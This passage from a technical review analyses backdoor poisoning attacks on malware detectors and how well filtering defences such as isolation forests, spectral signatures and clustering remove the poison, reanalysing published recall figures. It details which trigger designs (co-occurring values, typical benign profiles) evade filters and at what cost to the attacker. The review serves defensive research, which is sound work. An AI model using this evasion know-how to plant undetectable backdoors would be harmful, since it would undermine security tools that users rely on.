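Against rare-value triggers on LightGBM, this filter removed nearly twice as much poison as random removal would have. The poisoned share of the benign data fell from 2% to 1.1% for rare values and 1.3% for the rare combination. On EmberNN, the filter was only slightly better than random removal in one case and no better in the other. Against co-occurring triggers, it was clearly worse than random removal on both models, and the poisoned share rose to about 2.4%.

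Every run discarded a very large number of clean files, from about 90,000 to about 134,500. The data evidently contains many dense groups of ordinary benign software, and the silhouette score didn't reliably distinguish them from the poison.

The clustering may have worked even though the filter removed only some of the poisoned files. Suppose all 6,000 poisoned files had formed one perfect cluster, and the removal rule gave each file in it a 64% chance of being removed. More than 2,000 poisoned files would have survived. A rule that removed or kept whole clusters might have done much better with the same clusters, or much worse if it picked the wrong ones. The same group later built a defence on density-based clustering with a different way of deciding which clusters are suspicious.

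The minimum cluster size creates another problem. The 6,000 poisoned files were enough to form their own cluster, but 1,500 would be well below the minimum, so HDBSCAN could group them only with clean files. A defender could lower the minimum, but would then presumably find many more natural clusters.

### The isolation forest found all of the poison or almost none

The isolation forest ran with its default settings. The number of files it removed varied from run to run, so it presumably used a fixed cutoff on the anomaly score rather than removing a fixed number of files.

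| Model | Trigger | Poisons removed | Poison recall | Random removal | False-removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Rare values | 6,000 | 100% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| LightGBM | Rare combination | 6,000 | 100% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| LightGBM | Co-occurring values | 204 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| EmberNN | Rare values | 6,000 | 100% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| EmberNN | Rare combination | 6,000 | 100% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
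| EmberNN | Co-occurring values | 175 | 2.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

This filter works very well against rare-value triggers. If the goodware column counts only clean files, its false-removal rates for these triggers are 3.8–3.9% on LightGBM and 4.9–5.2% on EmberNN, still far below those of the other two filters.

Recall was probably close to either 0% or 100% because the poisoned files all have the same trigger feature values. If those features largely determine a file's path through the trees, all the poisoned files get similar scores, and a fixed cutoff will catch nearly all of them or very few.

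When the trigger used co-occurring values, most poisoned files fell below the cutoff. On LightGBM, the forest removed 204 poisoned files, while removing the same number of files at random would have removed about 179. On EmberNN, it removed 175, compared with 266 expected from random removal. This shortfall is too large to be chance, and it fits the idea that a co-occurring trigger makes a file look more typical.

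The isolation forest found the two rare-value triggers equally easily, even though the values in the rare combination can each be fairly common. It can detect an odd combination because it splits on one feature after another, and each split leaves fewer clean files that still match. But the result doesn't show how common each value was within the 32 features, so it is weak evidence that the forest can find any rare combination.

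### Why accuracy after retraining doesn't follow recall

After filtering, Severi and colleagues retrained each detector and measured its accuracy on triggered malware, which would be 100% for a harmless trigger.

| Model and trigger | No filter | Spectral signatures | HDBSCAN | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, rare values | 59.4% | 71.2% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| LightGBM, rare combination | 55.8% | 66.8% | 70.6% | 99.2% |
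| LightGBM, co-occurring values | 83.2% | 79.3% | 84.3% | 83.7% |
| EmberNN, rare values | 41.0% | 64.1% | 35.1% | 99.99% |
| EmberNN, rare combination | 83.4% | 86.3% | 58.5% | 99.99% |
| EmberNN, co-occurring values | 84.6% | 96.9% | 89.5% | 80.3% |

When the triggers used rare values, the isolation forest removed all the poison and the backdoor disappeared. In the other results, accuracy was much less clearly related to how much poison was removed. Spectral signatures raised accuracy from 41% to 64% on one EmberNN model, although they removed only the share of poison that random removal would. On another EmberNN model, HDBSCAN removed 42% of the poison, but accuracy fell by 25 percentage points.

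One reason is that a backdoor's strength isn't proportional to the amount of poison. The next table shows accuracy on triggered malware in the tests without filters, where the attacker could set any features. The triggers had 16 features, and the results are averaged over five runs. Each cell lists the results for rare values, rare combination and co-occurring values, in that order.

| Poisoned files | LightGBM | EmberNN |
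|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 4.3% / 2.5% / 0.8% | not reported |
| 3,000 | 1.4% / 1.0% / 0.7% | 18.9% / 21.0% / 11.7% |
| 6,000 | 0.2% / under 0.1% / under 0.1% | 33.5% / 36.8% / 11.1% |
| 12,000 | under 0.1% in all cases | 50.6% / 53.8% / 10.6% |

On LightGBM, 1,500 poisoned files were nearly as effective as 12,000.

The EmberNN results are stranger because the attack with rare-value triggers became weaker as the number of poisoned files grew. A filter that removes half of the poisoned files could therefore make the backdoor stronger. This may have happened with HDBSCAN, which left 2,925 and 3,501 poisoned files in the two EmberNN tests with rare-value triggers. Accuracy fell both times. But this can't be the whole explanation, because spectral signatures also removed some poisoned files, though far fewer, and accuracy rose.

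A filter also changes the clean data. All three removed only files labelled benign and kept all 300,000 malicious files. After HDBSCAN, one EmberNN model had about 162,000 benign files to learn from, so malware outnumbered them by nearly two to one. A model trained on this data will probably classify more files of every kind as malicious. This would raise its accuracy on triggered malware without weakening the backdoor, but it would also cause more false alarms. The table of filter results has no column for false alarms or for accuracy on clean files, so one can't tell how much of any improvement came from this effect.

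A model also learns the trigger more effectively from poisoned files that resemble malware, so removing a few hundred of these could matter more than removing a few hundred other poisoned files.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The filter results appear to be single runs, since they are whole counts with no measure of spread. In 2026, Utomo and colleagues repeated the test on LightGBM with more trigger types. When they chose the files to poison at random, attack success for these three triggers had a standard deviation of 6 to 15 percentage points over three runs on EMBER 2018. Their training set was smaller, but variation on that scale would easily explain a change from 83.2% to 79.3%.

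For these reasons, recall is a better measure than accuracy of how well the filters worked in this experiment. Accuracy is convincing evidence that a filter worked only where it returned to almost 100%.

### Weak attacks in the hardest cases

The co-occurring triggers that escaped every filter did little damage here, getting about 17% of malware past LightGBM and 15% past EmberNN before filtering. These results might seem to suggest that attackers have to choose between a strong trigger and one that is hard to find.

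The co-occurring triggers were weak in the filter tests at least partly because the attacker could edit only 17 features. In the tests without filters, when the attacker could choose any 16 features, 6,000 files with a co-occurring trigger got more than 99.9% of malware past LightGBM. Against EmberNN, 16-feature co-occurring triggers were stronger than either kind of rare-value trigger.

Severi and colleagues report that raising the poison to 2% of the training set made the 17-feature attacks on LightGBM about as strong as the unrestricted attacks at 1%. They tested the filters only at 1% and only on the 17-feature triggers, so the tests did not include a trigger that was both strong and hard to find.

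The table also doesn't show what accuracy would be without the poison that uses co-occurring triggers, because none of the filters removed all of it. These triggers use values that a clean model associates with benign software, so they might get some malware past even an unpoisoned detector. For rare-value triggers, the isolation forest did remove the poison, and accuracy was then at least 99.2%. That leaves little doubt that the poison had caused the drop in accuracy.

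### The full feature space, PDFs and Android apps

Severi and colleagues also ran the isolation forest on all 2,351 EMBER features. It found about 1% of the poison (60–70 of 6,000 files, according to the early version of the paper). For rare-value triggers, restricting it to 32 features raised recall to 100%. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that irrelevant features can hide a trigger.

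The researchers report similar failures on PDF files, with 12.5% recall, and on Android apps, with 0%. They take all three results as support for the earlier finding on images that poisoned and clean samples aren't separable enough in the original feature space.

The PDF result fits that explanation less well. The data comes from Contagio, a collection of 10,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, with 135 features each. The detector was a random forest, a set of decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the data and then vote. The trigger set 30 of the 135 features, so a random cut has a 22% chance of falling on one of them, and the chance that at least one of eight cuts does is

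1 − (1 − 30/135)⁸ ≈ 87%.

That is far above the 5.6% for 17 features out of 2,351. Most trees would test part of the trigger, but the forest missed seven eighths of the poisoned samples.

The type of trigger is a more likely cause. For both PDFs and Android apps, the researchers used only co-occurring triggers, which the forest also missed on EMBER when it examined just 32 features. The PDF and Android results therefore can't show whether the full feature space was the problem. Testing rare-value triggers or using fewer features would have separated the two explanations.

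Severi gives the three percentages without the number of clean files removed. The 12.5% recall on PDFs is no better than chance if the forest discarded 12.5% of all the PDFs labelled benign. If it discarded only 1% of them, the result is quite good, although most of the poison remained. Likewise, the 1% recall on EMBER shows that the filter failed to clean the data, but not whether it did better than random removal.

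The Android evidence is the thinnest. The backdoor worked, since an attack that poisoned 2% of the data lowered the linear SVM's accuracy on triggered malware to 42.9% on average. But the only filter result is 0% recall for one algorithm, one type of trigger and the full set of 545,000 features. The forest may have removed the wrong apps or hardly any apps at all. The researchers reduced the vectors to 991 features when they designed the attack, but they report no filter results on that smaller set. They also report no results for spectral signatures or HDBSCAN on Android apps or PDFs.

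### EmberNN's hidden layers went unused

Severi and colleagues ran every filter on the 32 selected input features for both models. This kept the procedure the same throughout, but it meant they didn't test the filters on EmberNN's latent representations. EmberNN has three hidden layers, so they could have run spectral signatures and activation clustering on it much as the inventors intended.

The experiment therefore can't show how much the lack of a hidden layer matters. Spectral signatures could have failed on LightGBM because trees have no latent representations, because the poison had correct labels, or because the rescaled features varied too much in other directions. Running the filter on EmberNN's hidden layers would have helped separate the first two explanations, since failure there would make the labels a more likely cause and success would make the lack of latent representations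 more likely.

The substitution went further for activation clustering. Severi and colleagues replaced k-means with HDBSCAN and clustered input features instead of reduced hidden-layer values. They kept only the silhouette score from the original tests for identifying poisoned clusters. The results are therefore evidence about density clustering of important features, but provide little evidence about activation clustering itself.

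Another finding in the paper suggests that hidden layers might have helped against some of the triggers. When the researchers added rare-value triggers to benign files in the unrestricted tests, a clean EmberNN often classified almost none of the files as benign. The poisoned files therefore resembled mislabelled malware, even though their benign labels were correct. A network trained on them would have to rely on the trigger to fit the label, as in the cases where the image filters worked well. Co-occurring triggers would create no such mismatch between file and label, because they changed the clean network's accuracy on the altered files by only about 0.3% on average.

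A defender could use this directly by training a model on trusted data and checking which benign-labelled files it gets wrong. The early version of the paper considered such a drop in accuracy as a warning sign but found that it couldn't distinguish poisoned files from legitimate ones, particularly with the stealthier triggers. Clean models also misclassify some unusual benign software. The experiment could have tested whether the hidden layers of a poisoned EmberNN separated the two groups any better, but it did not.

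## Tests on neural malware detectors and other tabular data

Severi and colleagues never ran their filters on EmberNN's hidden layers. In 2023, Tian and colleagues came closer to the original methods by running activation clustering on the last hidden layer of two neural malware detectors. They also tried an isolation forest and six other defences. Activation clustering and the isolation forest both failed again, but the attack used so little poisoned data that using a hidden layer was unlikely to help.

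### Thirty poisoned files among 300,000

One detector used EMBER, with 300,000 benign training files. The other used 1,507 Drebin features from 120,000 benign apps in the newer Android collection. Tian and colleagues planted 30 poisoned files in the EMBER data (0.01% of the benign files) and 100 in the Drebin data (0.08%), while Severi and colleagues had planted 6,000. Tian's triggers set 16 features to rare values, and accuracy on triggered malware fell to 0.018% on EMBER and 0.045% on Drebin.

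| Filter | Data | Poisons removed | Clean benign files removed | Poisons expected from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | EMBER | 0 of 30 | 6,839 | 0.7 |
| Activation clustering | EMBER | 2 of 30 | 39,343 | 3.9 |
| Isolation forest | Drebin | 0 of 100 | 500 | 0.4 |
| Activation clustering | Drebin | 0 of 100 | 6 | under 0.1 |

None of these results differs clearly from chance. Discarding 6,839 EMBER files at random would miss all 30 poisons about half the time, but a good filter would have found most of them. After retraining, accuracy on triggered malware was still below 0.1% in all four cases. Removing only some of the poisons would probably not have been enough, because a single poisoned file created a working backdoor in another EMBER test.

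Tian and colleagues ran the isolation forest with default parameters. They don't describe restricting it to important features, the step that made it work for Severi and colleagues.

Activation clustering was run with its default settings and the cluster-size test, which treats an unusually small cluster as suspect. It failed on both EMBER and Drebin. On EMBER, the suspect cluster held about 13% of the benign files, so it was probably a natural group of similar software. On Drebin, the suspect cluster held six apps, presumably extreme outliers.

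### Why so few poisons defeat clustering

K-means with two clusters looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance between samples and their cluster's centre. If a share ε of the samples is poisoned and lies a distance g from the clean average, splitting off the poison reduces that figure by

ε(1 − ε)g².

The alternative is to cut the clean data in half along its widest direction. If the data is bell-shaped in that direction, with standard deviation σ, this cut reduces the figure by 2σ²/π, or about 0.64σ². Splitting off the poison is therefore the better choice only if

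g > 0.8σ / √(ε(1 − ε)).

The table compares this gap with the gap at which Tran and colleagues' theorem guarantees that spectral signatures can separate the two groups.

| Poisoned share of the benign data | Gap needed for k-means | Gap needed for the spectral guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7σ | 7.7σ |
| 2% | 5.7σ | 17σ |
| 0.083% (100 of 120,000) | 28σ | 85σ |
| 0.01% (30 of 300,000) | 80σ | 245σ |

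These figures are rough, and the k-means figures would be higher if the clean data already formed two clumps. The formula depends only on the poisoned share and the gap, so the difficulty is the same for file sizes, yes-or-no permissions and hidden-layer values. A hidden layer can help only by making the gap enormous. The six Drebin apps suggest that k-means can isolate a tiny group if it is far enough away, but the 100 poisoned apps evidently were not far enough.

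Isolation forests don't have this problem, since they are designed for data with few anomalies. With 30 poisons in 300,000 files, about 97% of subsamples of 256 contain no poison, so the poisons can't mask one another. In trees built from those subsamples, every cut falls within the range of the clean files, so a poisoned file with an extreme value lands on the same side of each cut on that feature as the most extreme clean file. The forest more likely fails because so many of the features are irrelevant.

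In recent tests on images, detection depended on the poisoned share. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, planted mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 and flagged the smaller cluster in a class if it held at most 35% of the samples. With 500 poisoned images, about 9% of the class they joined, clustering caught 92% of them. With 2,500, or a third of the class, it caught 96%. With 5,000, it caught none in any of five runs, probably because the poison made up half of the class and neither cluster was small enough to flag. The poisoned share in even the 500-image test was about 900 times that in the EMBER test.

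*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) is a second study of a neural detector, with 10,000 Drebin-style features. It reports that activation clustering was ineffective at poisoning rates of 0.1–0.2% against a backdoor designed to protect only one malware family. This agrees with the results on Drebin, but the backdoor's selectivity also makes it harder to detect, so the low poisoning rate may not be the only cause.

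### Defences that change the model or its inputs

Tian and colleagues had slightly more success with defences that don't try to find the poisoned files. One used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, in the hope that the reconstruction would lose the trigger. With 64 values in the compressed layer, accuracy on triggered malware recovered to between 29% and 92% on Drebin, depending on the trigger. The method consistently failed on EMBER, where accuracy reached only 2.2% in the main test.

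Training with DP-SGD, a technique from privacy research that clips updates and adds noise to them, restored accuracy on triggered malware to at least 94% on both datasets. But accuracy on clean files fell from 99.3% to about 86% on EMBER and from 98.3% to about 92% on Drebin. Pruning sensitive neurons and training on adversarial examples had almost no effect.

Two other methods inspect the trained network for signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, returned 37 features for EMBER and four for Drebin, none of which belonged to the real trigger. MNTD trains a classifier on thousands of clean and backdoored networks to tell them apart. Its area under the ROC curve, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.84 on EMBER but 0.53 on Drebin. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of features an attacker can edit, which is 35 on EMBER and more than 900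 on Drebin. Even on EMBER, MNTD can only detect that a model has a backdoor, and the defender still has to find the poisoned samples.

Backdoor filtering did no better in a recent test on detectors that read raw bytes. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a defence that isolates the samples a network learns most easily. It isolated none of 320 poisoned files on one detector and eight on another, while accuracy on clean files fell to 56% and 50%, respectively.

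### Compressing sparse value ranges

Tian and colleagues suspect that most of the defences failed because their designers had other data in mind, such as images, whose pixels all share a fixed range. A model can attach a label to one of EMBER's nearly empty value ranges without making mistakes on clean files. Their remedy is to remove such ranges before training:

1. Find the first and third quartiles of each feature, Q1 and Q3, and the distance between them, IQR. Replace any value below Q1 − 3 × IQR or above Q3 + 3 × IQR with that limit.
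2. Divide the range of features with very many distinct values, mainly the two byte histograms, into 100 equal bins.
3. Merge any bin that holds less than a chosen share of the samples into one of its neighbours, picking the neighbour with the more similar mix of benign and malicious files.

Tian and colleagues call the minimum share in step 3 the density. A density of 8% generally worked best on EMBER. This limits each feature to at most 12 different values, because each value must cover at least 8% of the samples.

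The first step may remove all the information from some features. If a feature is zero in more than three quarters of the files, both quartiles are zero, and the rule, applied literally, makes the feature constant. Many hashed import entries are probably zero that often. The detector's accuracy on clean files still fell only from about 99.3% to 99.175%, although false alarms rose from 0.48% to 0.74% of benign files.

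Compressing the features made the backdoor much harder to plant. On the original features, 30 poisoned files reduced accuracy on triggered malware to almost zero. On the compressed features, 2,000 files reduced it only to 41.5%, even though Tian and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew about the compression and could change any feature.

Compression removes rare values but leaves rare combinations of the remaining values. If four independent features each have a value found in 8% of files, only about 12 of 300,000 files will have all four values. An attacker with 16 features can still build a combination that no clean file contains, which may be why 2,000 poisons still had a considerable effect.

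Binary features can be compressed less because they have no range to shorten. Tian and colleagues could only drop rare strings from the Drebin data. Removing those found in under 1% of training apps left 968 of the 1,507 features and hardly affected clean accuracy (98.2%). But with 300 poisoned apps, accuracy on triggered malware was 4.3%. A string found in 1% of apps is still fairly rare. Raising the threshold to 16% left 78 features and lowered clean accuracy to 97.4%. The 1% threshold generally gave the better balance of accuracy and robustness.

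### Which defences improved after compression

The next table gives accuracy on triggered malware, then on clean files, for detectors trained on the compressed data. The ranges cover three noise settings.

| Defence | EMBER, 2,000 poisons | Drebin, 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% / 99.2% | 4.3% / 98.2% |
| Autoencoder | 95.1% / 97.7% | 75.6% / 97.2% |
| Noisy training | 96.8–99.7% / 81.1–82.4% | 92.6–95.9% / 91.6–91.7% |
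| Neural Cleanse with fine-tuning | 97.4% / 98.7% | 96.7% / 98.0% |
| Isolation forest | 95.5% / 88.1% | 14.3% / 97.7% |

The autoencoder, which had failed on the original EMBER features, now restored accuracy on triggered malware to 95.111% according to the main text, or 90.111% according to the appendix. Either is a large improvement, but errors on clean files nearly tripled, from 0.8% to 2.3%.

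Neural Cleanse did best overall. On EMBER it recovered six of the 16 trigger features, along with three wrong ones. Tian and colleagues took a clean set of 60,000 files, added all nine features to 6,000 malicious files in it, and continued training the network on that set. The same training without the added features did not remove the backdoor. A defender would need 60,000 trusted files, a tenth as many as in the labelled training set.

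The isolation forest's 95.5% on EMBER looks like a success until one counts the files it removed.

| Filter on compressed data | Data | Poisons removed | Poisons expected from random removal | False-removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | EMBER | 1,862 of 2,000 | about 1,380 | 68.7% |
| Activation clustering | EMBER | 6 of 2,000 | 99 | 5.0% |
| Isolation forest | Drebin | 53 of 300 | 13 | 4.4% |
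| Activation clustering | Drebin | 63 of 300 | 140 | 46.7% |

On EMBER the forest removed 93% of the poison but also 206,043 clean files. The poisoned share of the remaining data fell from about 0.7% to 0.15%, but malware then outnumbered benign files by more than three to one. That imbalance probably explains much of the drop in clean accuracy and some of the rise in accuracy on triggered malware. The default cutoff evidently didn't suit the compressed data. A defender could instead have removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring files, but there are no results for that.

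On Drebin, the forest did four times as well as random removal, yet it left 247 of the 300 poisoned apps in place.

Activation clustering did worse than chance on both datasets, even though it now had far more poison to find. Poisoned files that share a trigger may well end up close together in the hidden layer, but k-means gives no guarantee that they will form the smaller cluster. On EMBER, 1,994 of the 2,000 ended up in a cluster that the filter kept. Accuracy on triggered malware still rose from 41.5% to 53.6% after retraining, and removing six poisoned files is unlikely to have been the reason. (The accuracies printed for clustering on compressed Drebin data are identical to those for the uncompressed data, so they are probably a copying error.)

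### Hidden layers on other kinds of table

Tests on tables from outside malware research used much more poison, and in some of them filtering on a hidden layer's values did help. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) applied spectral signatures to a 64-value layer of TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The data included loan records, particle-physics measurements and descriptions of forest land. The poisoned rows had the wrong label, and in most cases their scores were clearly different from those of clean rows.

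The main exception was the physics data with a trigger made of common values. A clean network already put most rows with those values in the attacker's class, so the backdoored network could do the same without representing poisoned rows differently from clean ones. The filter also mostly failed on the other datasets when Pleiter and colleagues chose trigger values common in the attacker's class. On the forest data the poisoned rows remained distinguishable, but a class without poison showed a similar pattern, so a defender might have discarded clean rows. The results are plots of scores and don't include the share of poisoned rows the filter caught.

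In *CatBack* (2025), Tajalli and colleagues tested spectral signatures on three neural networks and five tabular datasets, using a trigger that adds the same offsets to every poisoned row instead of setting its features to the same values. They gave the filter the true poisoning rate and used the attack settings they considered easiest to detect. It still failed in more than three quarters of cases, and most of its successes were on the smallest dataset, which had 11,162 bank-marketing records. The poisoned rows were again mislabeled, which usually makes them easier to find.

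### Outlier detection on census and forest data

Tajalli and colleagues also ran two outlier detectors, an isolation forest and DBSCAN, directly on the rows of two tables, one of census records and one of forest data. Each table had 2% of its rows poisoned. DBSCAN groups rows in dense regions and marks rows with too few neighbours as noise.

| Filter | Data | Poisons removed | Poison recall | Random removal | False-removal rate |
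|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Census | 0 of 520 | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Isolation forest | Forest | 0 of 9,296 | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| DBSCAN | Census | 94 of 520 | 18.1% | 54.9% | 55.6% |
| DBSCAN | Forest | 2,123 of 9,296 | 22.8% | 14.0% | 13.8% |

The isolation forest flagged exactly as many rows as were poisoned, 520 in the census data and 9,296 in the forest data, so it must have been set to remove rows at the true poisoning rate. Removing that many rows at random would have caught about 10 of the poisoned census rows and 186 of the poisoned forest rows. The isolation forest caught none, which is far worse than chance and suggests that the poisoned rows looked more ordinary than many clean ones. That would fit the attack, which keeps altered rows close to the most common value in each column.

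The census table has only 12 features, so irrelevant features can't explain this failure as they might on EMBER. The forest had also failed on 32 EMBER features when the trigger used values that occur together.

On the census data, DBSCAN discarded more than half of the clean rows but less than a fifth of the poisoned ones, which raised the poisoned share from 2% to 3.6%. On the forest data, it did better than random removal, but the poisoned share fell only to 1.8%. The paper reports an F1 score of about 0.014 for the forest data, but its counts give 0.057, which is still very low.

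### Distances in a learned space

These tests count the poisoned files that a filter removed, but they don't measure how far the poisoned files lay from the clean data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) reports a related distance, but it appears to be for malware carrying the trigger, not for the poisoned training files. Those files are benign and may lie closer to other benign files than the triggered malware does.

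They used a contrastive autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input while keeping samples of the same class close together and those of different classes apart. After training it on poisoned data, they measured the distance d from each triggered sample to the centre of the benign class and converted it to a score,

|d − m| / (b × m),

where m is the median distance for benign training samples and b is a constant.

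The scores depended heavily on the size of the learned space. On Bodmas, a Windows dataset with EMBER-type features, average scores ranged from 386 to 1,016 when the autoencoder compressed each file to eight values. With 128 values, the averages were between 1.9 and 4.2 for two of the three ways of making the trigger and about 15 for the third. On Android apps with 16,978 binary features, the averages ranged from 25 to 92 across both sizes.

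Yang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder runs out of room near the benign centre. It has to keep the poisoned samples distinct enough to reconstruct them, so it moves samples with the trigger further out as the number of poisons grows. The eight-value results on Bodmas fit this explanation, since all three average scores were higher at 1,000 poisons than at 100. With 128 values, which give the autoencoder more room, all three were slightly lower at 1,000 than at 100.

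## How detection changes with the values in the trigger

The earlier experiments differ in their data, models, filters and amounts of poison, which makes it hard to tell how much of a filter's success depends on the trigger alone. In October 2026, Utomo and colleagues published a more controlled comparison. They trained LightGBM on two datasets and, within each one, changed only the values of the trigger's features, keeping the features themselves and the poisoning rate the same. An isolation forest's recall ranged from 100% to zero.

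### Eight sets of values for the same features

The training sets were one-fifth samples of the labelled data, with 120,000 files from EMBER 2018 and 208,000 from EMBER2024 Win64. Half of each was benign. Utomo and colleagues set the poisoning rate to 1% and tried eight types of trigger values. Three came from Severi and colleagues: rare values, rare combinations and co-occurring values. The other five were new:

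- *Benign-leaning values* are ones that a clean model treats as signs of benign software, however rare they are.
- *Benign-leaning values of limited rarity* also have to fall within a set range of frequencies.
- *Fixed-position values* come from the same point in each feature's distribution.
- *Partly co-occurring values* have some support from clean files that contain them together, but the match is looser than for a co-occurring-value trigger.
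- *Typical benign profiles* copy the values of representative benign files.

The researchers tested each type twice, once in randomly chosen benign files and once in benign files that resemble malware. Accuracy on clean files did not reveal the backdoors, varying by no more than 0.4 percentage points across all the triggers within each dataset.

All three filters examined 32 selected, standardised features. The isolation forest and spectral signatures each had a removal budget of 2%, so random removal would have a recall of 2%. HDBSCAN had no fixed budget.

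### Isolation forest recall

| Trigger values | EMBER 2018, random files | EMBER 2018, malware-like files | EMBER2024, random files | EMBER2024, malware-like files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rare combination | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Benign-leaning | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Benign-leaning, limited rarity | 89.0% | 90.3% | 83.6% | 78.9% |
| Fixed position | 26.3% | 6.3% | 22.8% | 29.1% |
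| Partly co-occurring | 3.6% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 10.3% |
| Co-occurring | 0.1% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Typical benign profile | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Random removal* | *2%* | *2%* | *2%* | *2%* |

The filter did about 50 times as well as random removal against the first two types, but mostly worse than random against the last two. Utomo and colleagues don't give the number of poisoned files, but 1% of 120,000 is 1,200, and random removal would catch about 24 of those. With co-occurring values on EMBER 2018, the isolation forest caught an average of about one in random files and none in malware-like files.

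The fixed-position results are well above chance, but they would still leave most of the poisoned files in place. A recall of 6.3% would miss more than 1,100 of the 1,200 poisoned files. Even 29.1%, the best result for this type, would miss about 1,475 of 2,080 on EMBER2024.

The paper also doesn't report how many clean files the filters removed. The two filters with a budget can't have removed many, because 2% of 120,000 files is 2,400. Even if all of those were clean and benign, the false-removal rate was at most about 4%. If the filters examined only the benign-labelled files, the budget was 1,200 files, the same as the number of poisons, and 100% recall would mean that they removed no clean files. A real defender wouldn't know the poisoning rate and would be unlikely to choose a budget that matched it so closely.

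According to the paper, each figure is an average of three runs. However, the EMBER 2018 recall figures all fit two runs with 1,200 poisons each, and several can't come from three. For example, the printed average for typical benign profiles is 0.04%, but one poison caught in three runs would give 0.03% and two would give 0.06%. The averages may therefore cover only two runs, which would make the reported standard deviations very rough. That hardly matters when comparing types with 100% and zero recall, but it does matter for types with recall in between.

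### Why shared values defeat an outlier detector

An isolation forest scores a file only on its values in the 32 features, so a clean file and a poisoned file with the same values get the same score. The trigger fixes some of these features, and the rest vary from file to file. If the rest vary the same way in poisoned files as in clean files that already match the trigger, no ranking based on the 32 features can separate the two groups.

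Suppose 1,200 of 60,000 benign-labelled files are poisoned and another 3,000 clean files contain the trigger's values. Even if a filter limited to removing 1,200 files took all of them from this combined group of 4,200, it would catch only about 343 poisoned files, a recall of 29%, because it would have to remove clean matches at the same rate.

An outlier detector will fall far short of that limit because it flags files in sparsely populated regions, and a region with 4,200 similar files is crowded. The poisoned files add to the crowding, so the more files an attacker plants with such a trigger, the more ordinary each one looks.

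This can happen even with few clean matches. If 100 clean files matched, a perfect filter could reach a recall of 92% within the same budget. But the pattern would occur in 1,300 files, all with individually ordinary values, and an isolation forest would be unlikely to give any of them a short path. A defender with trusted data could notice that the pattern had become 13 times as common, but an isolation forest has no earlier frequency to compare against.

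Recall can fall below 2%, because a trigger that replaces an odd file's unusual values with common ones makes the filter less likely to discard the file.

### Spectral signatures and HDBSCAN

Utomo and colleagues report only ranges across the two datasets for the other two filters. The ranges cover four trigger types, all in malware-like files, so there are no published figures for these filters on fully co-occurring values. The table gives the isolation forest's results for the same cases.

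| Filter | Rare values and rare combinations | Fixed-position and partly co-occurring values | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 99.7–100% | 1.1–29.1% | 2% |
| Spectral signatures | 58.7–97.7% | 0.8–9.8% | 2% |
| HDBSCAN | 64.1–76.8% | 26.5–43.7% | not known |

Spectral signatures worked surprisingly well on conspicuous triggers, catching 59–98% of the poison while discarding only 2% of the data. In the tests by Severi and colleagues, the same filter did no better than chance on rare-value triggers, catching 15–16% of the poison while discarding 15% of the data. LightGBM still had no hidden layer to inspect, so a hidden layer can't be essential when the trigger is conspicuous.

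The difference in scaling probably explains much of the improvement. Severi and colleagues rescaled each feature to between −1 and 1, which can leave a rare value with almost no effect on the variance. After standardising, the most extreme trigger possible in 17 features has a variance of nearly 17 along its direction. If the filter examines only 32 features, the other 15 can have a variance of at most 15 along any direction, even if they are perfectly correlated. A strong enough trigger therefore has a good chance of determining the direction the filter finds.

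A less extreme trigger loses this advantage quickly. If its values lie 1.5 standard deviations from the clean average in each of the 17 features, 2% poison adds only

17 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 1.5² ≈ 0.75

to the variance along its direction. An average correlation of 0.03 among the 32 features would be enough to outweigh that. This fits the drop to between 0.8% and 9.8%, though the two studies also used different editions of EMBER and different amounts of data, so the role of scaling is an inference.

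HDBSCAN's figures are harder to judge because the recall expected from random removal depends on how many files the filter discarded. In the earlier tests it discarded between 31% and 46% of the benign-labelled data. If it discarded a similar share here, a recall of 27–44% would be about what random removal achieves. Its settings may also have limited its best results. Utomo and colleagues set a "minimum keep probability" of 0.2, which suggests that every file had at least a one in five chance of staying in the data. If so, recall couldn't go much above 80%, and 77% would be close to the maximum.

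### How much stealth costs the attacker

The next table gives the attack success rate for the same triggers before any filtering.

| Trigger values | EMBER 2018, random files | EMBER 2018, malware-like files | EMBER2024, random files | EMBER2024, malware-like files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 77.7% | 97.9% | 15.7% | 99.1% |
| Rare combination | 69.7% | 98.9% | 15.4% | 99.0% |
| Benign-leaning | 74.8% | 88.7% | 17.4% | 93.4% |
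| Benign-leaning, limited rarity | 60.7% | 95.4% | 15.5% | 95.8% |
| Fixed position | 45.6% | 93.7% | 9.7% | 92.7% |
| Partly co-occurring | 28.8% | 79.3% | 11.4% | 98.9% |
| Co-occurring | 46.9% | 86.9% | 7.2% | 72.3% |
| Typical benign profile | 5.8% | 42.7% | 2.7% | 67.2% |

When the poison was in random files, the four types that the isolation forest mostly caught all had higher attack success than the four it mostly missed. On EMBER 2018, the first four averaged 71% and the other four 32%. That gap of 39 percentage points shrank to about 20 when the poison was in malware-like files. On EMBER2024, the gap widened from about 8 points to 14, and every type was far stronger than in random files. On both datasets, the two groups' success rates overlapped when the poison was in malware-like files.

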